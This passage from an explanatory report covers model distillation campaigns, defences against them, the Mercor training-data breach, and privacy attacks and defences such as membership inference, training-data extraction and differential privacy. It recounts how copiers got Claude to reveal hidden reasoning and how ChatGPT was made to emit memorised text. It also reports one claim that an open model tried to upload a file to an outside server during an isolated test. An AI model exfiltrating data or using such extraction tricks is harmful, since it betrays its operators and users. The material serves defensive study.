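DeepSeek had already faced such allegations in early 2025, when R1 appeared, and its researchers later rebutted them. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, covered the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and pointed out that distillation is common across the industry. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China warned in September of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

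Tian is right that the technique is common, and Fortune (2026) describes a long-running debate about where standard practice ends and fraud begins. But this doesn't answer the more specific complaint about fake identities, stolen payment cards and stolen API keys, because a company could object to those even if it considered all distillation legitimate.

### How much the copied answers help

A better reason for doubt is that nobody outside the accused companies knows how much the data improved their models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. Large language models learn most of their general knowledge from trillions of tokens of text, so a few billion tokens of Claude's answers can't account for all of it. Those answers could still matter a great deal in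 the later stages of training, which use much less data.

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of teaching small models to solve mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning alone nearly always worked better than distillation alone, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning worked best. The distilled models could solve more of the hard problems if they had many attempts, and reinforcement learning then made them more reliable.

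This suggests that copied answers give a laboratory a head start, after which it still needs a lot of computing power and skill. The models that got both kinds of training had at most three billion weights, so the head start may be larger or smaller for a leading model. Anthropic says it found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but gives no figures.

### Hiding scores and limiting queries

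An owner can make exact extraction harder by returning less information. For example, a service that classifies images or loan applications can return only its decision, without the probability. Tramèr and colleagues found that attackers could still make copies that agreed with the originals on more than 99% of inputs, but needed up to 100 times as many queries. Going from 41 queries to 4,100 is a minor obstacle if each costs a fraction of a cent, but a serious one if each costs a dollar. Honest users also lose useful information when the probability is left out, since a doctor would treat a 51% chance of cancer very differently from a 99% chance.

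For language models, Carlini and colleagues suggested that owners stop customers from using biases and log-probabilities in the same request, which would make their attack about ten times more expensive. Removing the bias setting would stop the attack, but some customers use biases to keep a model's output in a fixed format. Replacing biases with a list of forbidden tokens would preserve some of those uses. An owner can also add fake columns to the last layer so that an attacker measures the wrong width. In one demonstration, the smallest version of GPT-2 appeared to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768.

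None of this does much against distillation, which needs only the text of the answers.

Query limits can't protect a model that someone can copy with 41 queries, because almost any real customer needs more than that. They should work better against distillation, which takes many thousands of queries, but a copier with enough accounts can stay under any reasonable limit. The campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February averaged about 690 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could easily reach that number, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop many paying customers.

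### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their models' full reasoning traces secret and show users a summary, which makes simple copying less effective. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) found that a student model improved little when trained directly on answers and summaries, but substantially when trained on approximate reasoning reconstructed from them.

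Javaheri and colleagues tested what happens when the copier follows distillation with reinforcement learning, using a Llama model with three billion weights as the student. After distillation alone, students trained on reconstructed reasoning did worse than those trained on the real traces, but the gap almost disappeared after reinforcement learning. The results were similar for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. The researchers had no full traces from Google's Gemini to compare, but they expect its summaries to leak enough too.

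The experiments covered only mathematics and did not target the companies' strongest models. Still, the explanation should apply more widely. A reconstruction doesn't have to match the original reasoning if it shows the student a method that works, since reinforcement learning can correct many of the mistakes.

An owner could make the summaries vaguer, but a mathematician who asks for a proof needs its steps, and those steps are also useful for training a competing model. Even the current summaries make it harder for users to check how a model reached its answer. They can also help protect passwords and other secrets that a model has memorised, which sometimes appear in full traces.

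Some copiers have also obtained the hidden reasoning traces. Claude's API returns an encrypted reference to its reasoning so that a conversation can continue. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek found ways to make Claude turn these references back into readable text. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing the parts of a conversation that come before the reasoning, a common trick for revealing it. This restriction could inconvenience honest developers who shorten old messages to save money.

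### Finding campaigns that use many accounts

A single request from someone copying a model often looks normal. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Thousands of customers might send something similar. Such prompts become suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same ability.

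Anthropic therefore looks for accounts that behave alike and tries to trace them to one organisation instead of banning them one by one. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for warning signs such as a new account that immediately uses its full allowance, or a personal subscription with a whole company's traffic. They also want model developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare records, since a campaign may send only part of its traffic through each of them.

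This approach has had some success. Anthropic caught MiniMax before it released its model, and banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using. But Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from over 3,500 accounts. Javaheri and colleagues conclude from the public reports that developers currently recognise most campaigns after the copier already has the answers.

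Detection is also much less useful if the copier never contacts the owner. Anthropic says SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had got them from apps and resellers. Those people may have been asking ordinary questions, in which case nothing in the traffic would reveal a copying campaign. Martindale considers this harder to stop than direct copying.

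Searching for related accounts requires the model's owner to store and compare what customers send, which reduces their privacy. The search can also flag honest customers. For example, a law firm that has Claude summarise 50,000 contracts sends many similar requests in a short time, as someone copying the model would. Anthropic can ask the holder of a suspicious account for identity documents, which lets an honest customer clear things up but may be unwelcome to someone with good reasons for staying anonymous.

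### Sending suspected copiers to a weaker model

Anthropic diverts requests to Fable that it suspects of distillation to an older model, as it does with risky cybersecurity requests. False alarms do less harm this way because the user still gets an answer. The protection is limited, though, since the older model's answers may still be better than anything the copier's own model can produce.

The best public evidence comes from the related cybersecurity classifiers. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up because the classifiers made Fable's answers too poor. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. The classifiers therefore protected Fable but didn't stop Zhipu from collecting similar data from other models.

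Classifiers suit cybersecurity because most users never ask for attack code. Coding and general reasoning are harder to protect this way because most customers pay for those abilities. The NSA, CISA and the FBI say that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, which suggests that the classifiers missed much of the copying. Anthropic's September report doesn't mention this, though it covers only selected cases. It also doesn't state how often the distillation classifier catches copiers or diverts honest users.

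### Altering answers to spoil them as training data

Researchers have also tried to make models produce answers that are useful to people but bad for training other models. The best-known method, antidistillation sampling, uses a small model as a stand-in for the one the copier is training. As the owner's model generates an answer, the method estimates which tokens would most help train the stand-in and makes them less likely.

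Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, developed a cheaper method called product of experts. It combines the probabilities that the owner's model and a weaker model give to each possible next token:

new probability ∝ (owner's model)<sup>1−γ</sup> × (weaker model)<sup>γ</sup>

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the owner's model gives one token 80% and another 20%, the weaker model gives them 20% and 80%, and γ is 0.5. For each token, multiplying the two probabilities and taking the square root gives √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, so after rescaling each has a 50% chance. The owner's model loses its advantage where it is more accurate than the weaker model, and changes little where the two agree.

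Allouah and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One student model learned equally from every answer, while the adaptive student first estimated how useful each answer was and learned more from the most useful ones.

| Version of the owner's model | Its own accuracy | Ordinary student | Adaptive student | Time to write answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
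| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Product of experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Antidistillation sampling looks very effective against the ordinary student. Against the adaptive student, it lowers the copier's accuracy by five points, but it lowers the owner's model's accuracy by the same amount and makes each answer take almost three times as long to write. Product of experts does slightly better, but still reduces accuracy for paying customers nearly as much as for the copier. A real copier could also send new prompts or rewrite the answers it had, which the adaptive student never did.

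Reinforcement learning weakens the defence further. Javaheri and colleagues applied antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which reduced the accuracy of the owner's model by 10%, 30% and 86% in relative terms. After reinforcement learning, student models trained on answers from the two weaker settings did about as well as one trained on unaltered answers. The student model trained at the strongest setting still did worse, but that setting also made the owner's model nearly useless. The researchers think that even the 10% loss would be too much for a company with competitors.

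Users may also notice the changes. According to *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), antidistillation sampling often produces ungrammatical reasoning, nonsense words and endless repetition. Another method, DOGe, makes a model change the subject abruptly or repeat itself in different words. *Hiding in Plain Sight* proposes a defence that keeps the reasoning coherent but makes it worse for training.

Other recent designs try to keep the final answer accurate. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) lets the model solve the problem normally and rewrites its reasoning afterwards. But *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) warns that a defence can score well by keeping the answer right while ruining the reasoning, which doesn't help a student or an auditor who needs to follow it. Any method that keeps the reasoning clear and correct has the same problem as summaries, because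 a copier can learn from that reasoning.

An owner could reduce the harm to honest users by altering answers only for suspected copiers. The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend this and say the changes should be subtle, since some copiers already test the answers they collect for signs of tampering. But a customer wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers without knowing it. That could be more harmful than a refusal if the customer is using the model to check a bridge design or a drug dose.

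## Protecting the training data

A model's answers can reveal some of its training data to anyone who queries it, and encryption does little to prevent this. Encryption protects the data in storage and in transit between computers, but people have to read the data to label them.

### From collection to the finished model

Suppose a company wants a model that summarises doctors' letters, and three hospitals agree to supply the letters.

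| Stage | Who holds the keys | Who can read the letters | What encryption stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | The hospitals, then the company | Hospital staff and the company's import software | Someone tapping the connection |
| Labelling | The company or its vendor | The people who label, and the vendor's administrators | Theft of a laptop or disk |
| Storage | The company, often through a cloud key service | Any account with permission to decrypt | Theft of disks and backups |
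| Training | The training program | That program, and whoever runs the machine unless it has an enclave | Reading the memory from outside, if there is an enclave |
| Finished model | Users need no key | Anyone who can make the model repeat them | Nothing, if the attacker may query the model |

Encrypting the connection does not help against an attacker who wants to change the data rather than read it. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on machine learning systems, describes attackers who take over expired web addresses that people still trust and put harmful content there. The download is still encrypted and comes from the right address, but a company can detect the swap by comparing each file with a cryptographic fingerprint of the original, provided the original was sound.

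In June 2026, data that Meta had been gathering from its employees' computers to train AI leaked inside the company, according to Landymore (2026) in *Meta's Program That Spies on Every Employee's Computer Just Blew Up*. Meta then paused the programme, as IBTimes UK's *'Watching Really Smart People'* (2026) reported. Encryption cannot stop a leak like this if colleagues' accounts have permission to open the files. Collecting less data and giving fewer people access would help more.

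Training data is hard to protect during labelling because a worker has to read a letter about a patient to judge whether a summary of it is right. The company can remove names, give each worker only a few letters, and show them on a page that blocks downloads. A worker can still photograph the screen, and the mention of a rare illness in a small town may identify a patient even after the name is removed.

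A key service normally decrypts stored files for approved accounts, so a thief with an approved account's password can read everything that account can open. Least privilege, which means giving each account only the access it needs, limits the damage. The people who maintain the disks don't need the keys, and the training job needs to read the data but not to send it anywhere. Access controls are easy to misconfigure. *Towards Secure MLOps* cites the facial recognition company Clearview AI, where one wrong setting exposed credentials that gave access to its private code.

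During training, any code running in the same job can read the decrypted letters. The same survey mentions harmful scripts hidden in shared notebooks (documents that mix text with runnable code). Reviewing code and blocking outgoing connections are better defences against such scripts than encryption.

### The Mercor breach

Mercor, a San Francisco company, recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data for AI developers. At the start of April 2026 it confirmed a security breach, which it traced to an attack on LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services.

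The attack on LiteLLM itself began when hackers compromised Trivy, a scanner that LiteLLM's developers used to check their software for flaws. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, list three mistakes that made this worse in *Security Townhall Updates*. All the steps of building a release shared one environment, that environment held long-lived passwords for publishing LiteLLM, and the developers had not specified which version of Trivy to use. The compromised scanner could therefore read the publishing passwords.

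On March 24 the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the versions were available for about 40 minutes. Both searched any computer they were installed on for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, encrypted what they found and sent it to a server outside LiteLLM's control.

Mercor described itself as one of thousands of companies affected. The extortion gang Lapsus$ then published samples of Mercor's data and claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes. Nolan (2026) notes in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that it was unclear how the gang had got the samples. Mercor declined to say whether anyone had taken customers' or contractors' data, according to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*.

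The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) summarises a more detailed account from the hackers and court filings, which listed 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. These figures come from people with an interest in making the breach look large. But some information about Mercor's customers seems to have leaked, because the forum group that used Claude Mythos in April reportedly relied on it.

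Encrypting the disks would have made little difference if the attackers had a working database password. Passwords that expire within minutes would have helped more, as would specifying the exact version of each software component. LiteLLM's official packaged version did this, so people who ran it escaped the attack. A company can also delete identity documents once it has checked them, leaving less to steal.

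AI developers worried about their training methods as well as the contractors' details. A vendor's instructions can reveal which examples a developer chooses, how it wants them labelled and what it plans to improve. Mercor worked for several competitors at once. Meta paused its work with Mercor, while OpenAI investigated but continued its projects.

The contractors had less choice. According to one lawsuit, the breach left more than 40,000 people exposed to identity theft and fraud. Bindley (2026) reported in *USA* that at least seven class actions had been filed by April 22.

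Mercor recovered quickly from the breach. By July it had lost Meta's business because of the breach, but its customers still included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) announced that Mercor had raised $750 million in November at a valuation of $20 billion. That was twice its valuation before the breach. So a developer can't assume that fear of losing business will make a vendor careful, and has to check the vendor's security.

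### Training on data the developer can't read

The hospitals may refuse to give the company readable letters. They could encrypt the letters and release the keys only to an enclave whose attestation report matches an agreed training program. Judging by Asad and Grunseid's tests, this would slow training by only a little over 10%. The hospitals would still have to inspect the program, because an enclave would run even one that copied letters into its output.

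Federated learning leaves the letters where they are:

1. The company sends its current model to each hospital.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own letters.
3. Each hospital sends back the changes to the weights, called an update.
4. The company averages the updates, applies them to its model and starts again.

An update can reveal the data behind it. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Zhu, Liu and Han reconstructed training images and text from the information that participants exchange. Secure aggregation prevents the company from seeing any one hospital's update. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Here is how it works for a single weight:

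| Hospital | Real change | Secret numbers | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +20 (with B), +5 (with C) | 29 |
| B | 7 | −20 (with A), +9 (with C) | −4 |
| C | 1 | −5 (with A), −9 (with B) | −13 |

The company adds 29, −4 and −13 to get 12, which is also the sum of the original numbers, 4, 7 and 1. It learns the total but not the original numbers. Real systems use arithmetic that makes each masked number look completely random. They also need a way to remove the secret numbers of a participant who drops out, since these would no longer cancel.

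Bonawitz and colleagues (2017) designed the best-known secure aggregation protocol in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*. With about 16,000 participants and 17 million values in each update, it roughly doubled the data that participants had to send. The total of the updates can still reveal private information. If only two hospitals take part, each can subtract its own update from the total to find the other's.

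The exchanges use a lot of bandwidth when the model is large. At two bytes per weight, a hospital training a model with a billion weights downloads 2 gigabytes and uploads 2 gigabytes in every round, for a total of 400 gigabytes over 100 rounds. Participants can reduce this by training for longer between exchanges. Sani and colleagues (2024) did this in *Photon* to train language models with up to seven billion weights.

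In federated learning, every participant receives the model's weights, so a participating hospital could keep a copy of a proprietary model unless the owner made it train inside a secure enclave. Dishonest participants can also add harmful training examples that make the model reveal more about everyone else's data.

Secure multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption also work for training, but only with much smaller models. *Secure Quantized Training for Deep Learning* (Keller and Sun, 2022) used multiparty computation to train a small network to read handwritten digits. Training to 99.2% accuracy took 3.5 hours, when it normally takes minutes. *Piranha* (Watson, Wagh and Popa, 2022) used GPUs to train a larger image classifier in a little over a day. *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* (Rho et al., 2025) fine-tuned a small BERT-style language model under homomorphic encryption,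 training only a few added weights to keep the work manageable.

A hospital can use any of these methods to hide its letters during training, but it still has to worry about what the finished model has learned from them.

### Finding out whether someone was in the data

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to find out whether a model was trained on it. This can be harmful because membership itself can reveal private information. If a model was trained only on cancer patients' letters, for example, knowing that someone's letter was in the training data reveals that they had cancer.

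The attack works because models tend to give higher probabilities to examples they trained on. But any model will give an ordinary letter high probability, even if it didn't train on it. So the attacker can train imitation models, called shadow models, some with the letter and some without, and compare the hospital's model with both groups. Suppose the shadow models trained on the letter give its words an average probability of 40%, and the others give them 25%. If the hospital's model gives 39%, it probably trained on the letter.

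Large language models are harder targets. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan and colleagues found that attacks on models trained on huge text collections barely beat guessing in most settings. Such a model is trained on most passages only once or a few times. A model that a company fine-tunes repeatedly on the same few thousand letters would be much more vulnerable. Averages also hide the worst cases, because an attack that usually fails may still identify a few unusual patients with near certainty.

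An attacker who knows some facts about a person may be able to infer other facts from a model's outputs. In 2014, Fredrikson and colleagues inferred patients' genetic traits by combining facts such as age, height and weight with the outputs of a model that used genetic information to set drug doses.

### Getting memorised text out of a model

Language models sometimes memorise passages from their training data word for word. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-2 for this in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They generated 600,000 passages with the model and checked 1,800 that it predicted unusually well, for example compared with a smaller model. Of these, 604 were copies of training text, some of which contained people's names, phone numbers and email addresses.

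Training a model to behave as a polite assistant can hide memorised text without removing it. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. The model eventually began to produce other text, some of it copied from its training data. They collected more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages for about $200.

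Repetition makes memorisation much worse. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022), Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found that models generated a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. Deleting duplicates is a simple first step. It gives less protection to a patient whose address appears in a dozen different letters, because software that looks for repeated passages may not match the letters. Blocking answers that copy the training data has a similar weakness, since the model can give the same facts in other words.

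An owner can test whether a model memorises secrets by planting a fake one, such as a made-up account number, in the training data. If the trained model assigns that number a much higher probability than other random numbers, it has probably memorised real secrets too.

### Inferring confidential facts about a whole dataset

Some secrets aren't in any single record. A bank may want to sell a model trained on its customers but hide how many of them have defaulted on loans, because a high rate could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Confidential Business Information When Sharing Machine Learning Models*, studied how a buyer could work out this rate and how the bank could prevent it. The attack, called property inference, has four steps:

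1. The attacker gathers similar customer records, perhaps from its own business.
2. It draws many samples from these records, calculates the default rate in each, and trains a shadow model on each.
3. It trains an attack model to predict the default rate from a shadow model's weights. If the bank offers only API access, it uses the shadow model's answers to a fixed set of questions instead.
4. It gives the attack model the same information about the bank's model and gets an estimate of the bank's default rate.

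The bank can defend itself by first training its own attack model, then adjusting the weights of the model it wants to sell so that the attack fails but the predictions stay accurate. However, a real attacker can study the adjusted model and train a better attack.

Yang and colleagues therefore make the simulated attacker adapt. It pays more attention to the shadow models that most resemble the bank's model, and gives each one a weight proportional to

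e<sup>−d²/2σ²</sup>

where d is how far the shadow model is from the bank's model, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. They set σ² to 0.75, so a shadow model at distance 1 counts about seven times as much as one at distance 2. The bank adjusts its model, the attacker retrains, and they take turns until the bank's model stops changing.

Because training hundreds of shadow models is slow, Yang and colleagues trained 100 and estimated the weights of another 400 by calculating how changes to the training records would have shifted the weights of the first 100. In the case where the bank shares its weights, this reduced the time needed for the defence from 544 to 142 seconds.

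The method was tested on 45,211 records from a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing. The model predicted which customers would open a long-term deposit, and the attacker had to tell whether the default rate was above or below 5%. The test covered 100 ways of dividing the records between the bank and the attacker.

| Version of the defence | Attack success, buyer has the weights | Attack success, buyer can only query | Accuracy of the bank's model |
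|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 55% | 52% | 89.7% and 89.6% |
| Simulated attacker does not adapt | 60% | 61% | 90.0% and 89.0% |
| All shadow models trained in full | 50% | 50% | 89.0% and 89.3% |

Guessing would succeed half the time, so the defence seems to work well. But with 100 cases, chance can easily move a success rate by five percentage points, so the adaptive attacker's advantage in the table is uncertain. The accuracy figures are also less impressive given that about 88% of the customers in this dataset turned the deposit down. A model that always predicted "no" would be about 88% accurate but wouldn't help the marketing department find customers who would accept.

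The method did better than the alternatives in several other tests, including one where the bank wanted to hide the share of customers with a housing loan. In each case, the bank had to choose the fact to hide before it adjusted the model. Hiding the default rate gives no guarantee about other facts a competitor might want. The models were also tiny, so the results provide little evidence about language models.

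### Differential privacy

A bank or hospital that wants protection against attacks nobody has thought of yet needs a mathematical guarantee. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what comes out of training. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A randomised training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results:

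Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. The number δ (delta) allows for a small exception and is usually far below one in a million. If δ is zero, the method has pure differential privacy.

An attacker who thinks there is a 50% chance that the hospital trained on a patient's letter might study the model to find out. With pure differential privacy, the attacker's findings can multiply the odds by at most e<sup>ε</sup>, so the attacker's estimate can rise to at most e<sup>ε</sup> ÷ (1 + e<sup>ε</sup>). The limit is lower for an attacker whose initial estimate is 1%.

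| ε | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |

At ε = 8, differential privacy guarantees almost nothing. Real attacks usually fall well short of the worst case it allows, so a model with ε = 8 may still be quite safe in practice, but its owner needs experiments to support that claim.

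The guarantee holds whatever an attacker does with the finished model, whether they can only query it or have its weights and unlimited time. This makes it useful for models that the owner plans to distribute.

Differential privacy is defined for a single record, so its protection weakens when a patient has several. With pure differential privacy, ten records at ε = 1 get the protection of ε = 10, which is practically none. For the same reason, differential privacy doesn't hide a bank's default rate. If the bank has 10,000 customers, rates of 4% and 6% differ by 200 records, and the guarantee for 200 records is far too weak to hide that difference. A differentially private model is supposed to learn patterns that many records share, and the default rate is one of them.

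### Training with clipped and noisy gradients

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016) adapted ordinary training to meet this definition. In each step of training, a computer calculates a gradient for each example in a batch. The gradient is a list of numbers showing how to change the weights to reduce the error on that example. The private version shortens any gradient that is longer than a set limit (clipping) and adds random noise to the sum of the gradients.

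Take a model with only two weights, a batch of three letters and a limit of 1:

| Letter | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| B | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| C | (0, −2) | 2 | (0, −1) |

The clipped gradients add up to (0.9, 0.2). The computer adds random noise, say (0.5, −0.7), which makes the total (1.4, −0.5). It divides this total by three and uses the result, about (0.47, −0.17), to update the weights.

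Clipping keeps any one letter from moving the total by more than 1, and the noise is large enough to hide a change of that size. In this example, the noise also hides most of what the letters had in common and reverses the direction of the second weight's update. With 3,000 similar letters, the total would be about (900, 200), and the same noise would hardly matter. Private training therefore works best with very large batches, which need more computing power.

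Each training step reveals a little more about the data, so the owner has to keep a running total of ε and stop training before it exceeds the limit. Clipping shrinks the largest gradients most, and these often come from unusual examples, so a hospital's model may learn less about rare diseases than about common ones.

The company running the training can still read every letter. Hospitals that don't trust it would need to combine private training with an enclave or with federated learning and secure aggregation.

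### The cost in accuracy

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion weights trained with differential privacy from the start. Its privacy guarantee has an ε of 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion. Google prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of passages from its training data and detected no memorisation of the next 50. The table compares its approximate scores with those of Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy.

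| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11% | 40% | About 0% |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest ending) | 39% | 62% | 25% |
| PIQA (everyday physical problems) | 68% | 74% | 50% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text) | 62% | 63% | 62%, by always answering "yes" |

Google considers VaultGemma about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier, such as GPT-2. The comparison with Gemma 3 does not isolate the effect of privacy, because Google trained Gemma 3, unlike VaultGemma, by distillation from a larger model. Still, the large gap in general knowledge is to be expected, because a fact that appears in only one or two documents looks much like a private detail, and the noise hides both. The nearly equal scores on BoolQ are not reassuring, since neither model did noticeably better than always answering "yes".

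VaultGemma's privacy guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. It suits a secret that appears in one place but gives less protection to someone whose details appear in many documents.

Differential privacy reduces accuracy much less in fine-tuning, because the model has already learned the language and has to learn only a task from the private data. In *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Yu and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It scored 87.8% with differential privacy and 90.2% without. But their ε was 6.7, which would let an attacker starting from even odds become up to 99.9% certain that a record was in the data.

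A company training a model on hospital letters would probably start from a public model and make only the fine-tuning private. The privacy guarantee would then cover the patients in the letters, but not the people whose personal details were in the web pages used to train the public model.

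## Weighing openness against the risk of theft

An owner that publishes a model's weights no longer has to guard them against theft, because anyone can download them. But it gives up nearly all control over who uses the model and how, and people can search the model for memorised training data for as long as they like. An owner that keeps the weights private has to pay for security, and someone may still steal them.

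### A simple decision model

Suppose an owner has to choose between publishing a model's weights and selling access through an API. Publishing would bring an extra benefit, B, and cause an extra loss, L. But there is some probability, p, that rivals or attackers would get an equally capable model anyway, by building one, stealing one or downloading someone else's. The loss would then happen whatever the owner did, so it counts against publishing only with probability 1 − p. Publishing is worthwhile if:

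B > (1 − p) × L

Here is an illustration with invented numbers, in which B is 10 and L is 40:

| p | Expected loss from publishing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | Keep the model closed |
| 0.75 | 10 | Neither |
| 0.8 | 8 | Publish |

Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the harm that publishing a model adds. If ten published models can already write a convincing scam email, publishing an eleventh adds almost no risk, however much harm scam emails do.

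Theft raises p, but only for some attackers. A spy agency that steals a model will probably keep it to itself, while publication also gives it to criminals. Suppose 10 of the 40 in losses would come from foreign governments, with p = 0.8, and 30 from criminals, with p = 0.3. The expected loss from publishing is then 2 + 21 = 23, and the owner should keep the model closed. If p were 0.8 for everyone, the expected loss would be only 8, and the owner should publish.

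A high p can also reduce B. If another company is about to publish an equally good model, users will get many of the benefits of openness from that one. Suppose the other model would replace half of B. At p = 0.8, the expected benefit then falls from 10 to 6, which is less than the expected loss of 8. This weakens the argument that someone else will publish anyway. The case for openness is stronger when attackers would otherwise use a stolen model, because a stolen model gives honest users nothing and so does not reduce B.

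### What the formula leaves out

An owner can't withdraw a model after publishing it, so keeping it closed preserves the choice to publish later. Waiting is valuable if the owner expects to learn something in the meantime.

Suppose p is 0.8 and L is equally likely to be 10 or 70. The average is still 40, so publishing now has an expected gain of 10 − 8 = 2. The owner could test the model for six months to find out L, but the delay would reduce the benefit by a fifth, to 8. If L turns out to be 10, publishing then gains 8 − 2 = 6. If it turns out to be 70, the owner keeps the model closed and gains nothing. The average gain from waiting is 3, so waiting is better even though the formula gives a positive gain for publishing today. Waiting would not be better if the owner learned little from the tests or the model went out of date quickly.

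The formula also adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. If criminals use a published model to attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients bear most of the harm. An owner that bears only 10 of the 40 in losses will want to publish at p = 0.5, because its own expected loss is 5, although the total expected loss is 20. The same problem can lead to too little openness, because a developer has little reason to count benefits that go to others. For example, a university that builds a medical tool on a free model may pay the developer nothing.

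Developers' own decisions also affect p. If five developers each publish because they expect the others to, their expectations will all be correct, even if all five would have preferred that nobody published.

### The benefits of open weights

Download counts show that many people want open models. Alibaba's models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, according to Fortune (2026), which compared this with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. The comparison exaggerates Alibaba's lead, because Alibaba's figure covers all platforms and the others cover only Hugging Face. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) gives about 2.045 billion for Qwen on Hugging Face in 2026, which is still almost five times Google's figure. Download counts don't measure the number of users, though, because they include automated requests and one company's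 servers may fetch the same model many times.

Models that people build from an open model are somewhat better evidence, because each one takes some work to make. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report that found 151,448 models derived from Qwen on the site, with 180–210 added each day. Alibaba claims more than 300,000. Some of these are just compressed copies that run on cheaper hardware. Many come from outside large companies. Hugging Face (2026) found that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025.

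Nobody has a good estimate of the economic value of open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of their economic effects, so they looked at related work, including an estimate that open-source software will eventually contribute about 2.2% of national income. That figure is only a rough guide, because programmers can inspect and rebuild open-source software in a way they can't with most open-weight models.

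Open weights also let outsiders examine a model closely. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that some of the institute's safety research requires access to weights. It adds that users can run an open model without sending data to its developer, and that the developer can't change or withdraw a copy they depend on.

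In October 2026 the AI company Cohere said that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open Alibaba model, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. Cohere competes with Alibaba, so other researchers should repeat the test, which they can do because they can download the model. Customers of a closed model send their files to the owner's servers anyway and can't see what happens to them there.

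### The costs of open weights

A developer can still sell access to a model it has published, but so can any cloud company that downloads the file. In August Alibaba was reportedly planning to make large commercial users of its next open-weight model share their revenue, according to TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026). Such terms may work against a large cloud company, which is easy to find and sue, but are less likely to work against a company that runs the model privately.

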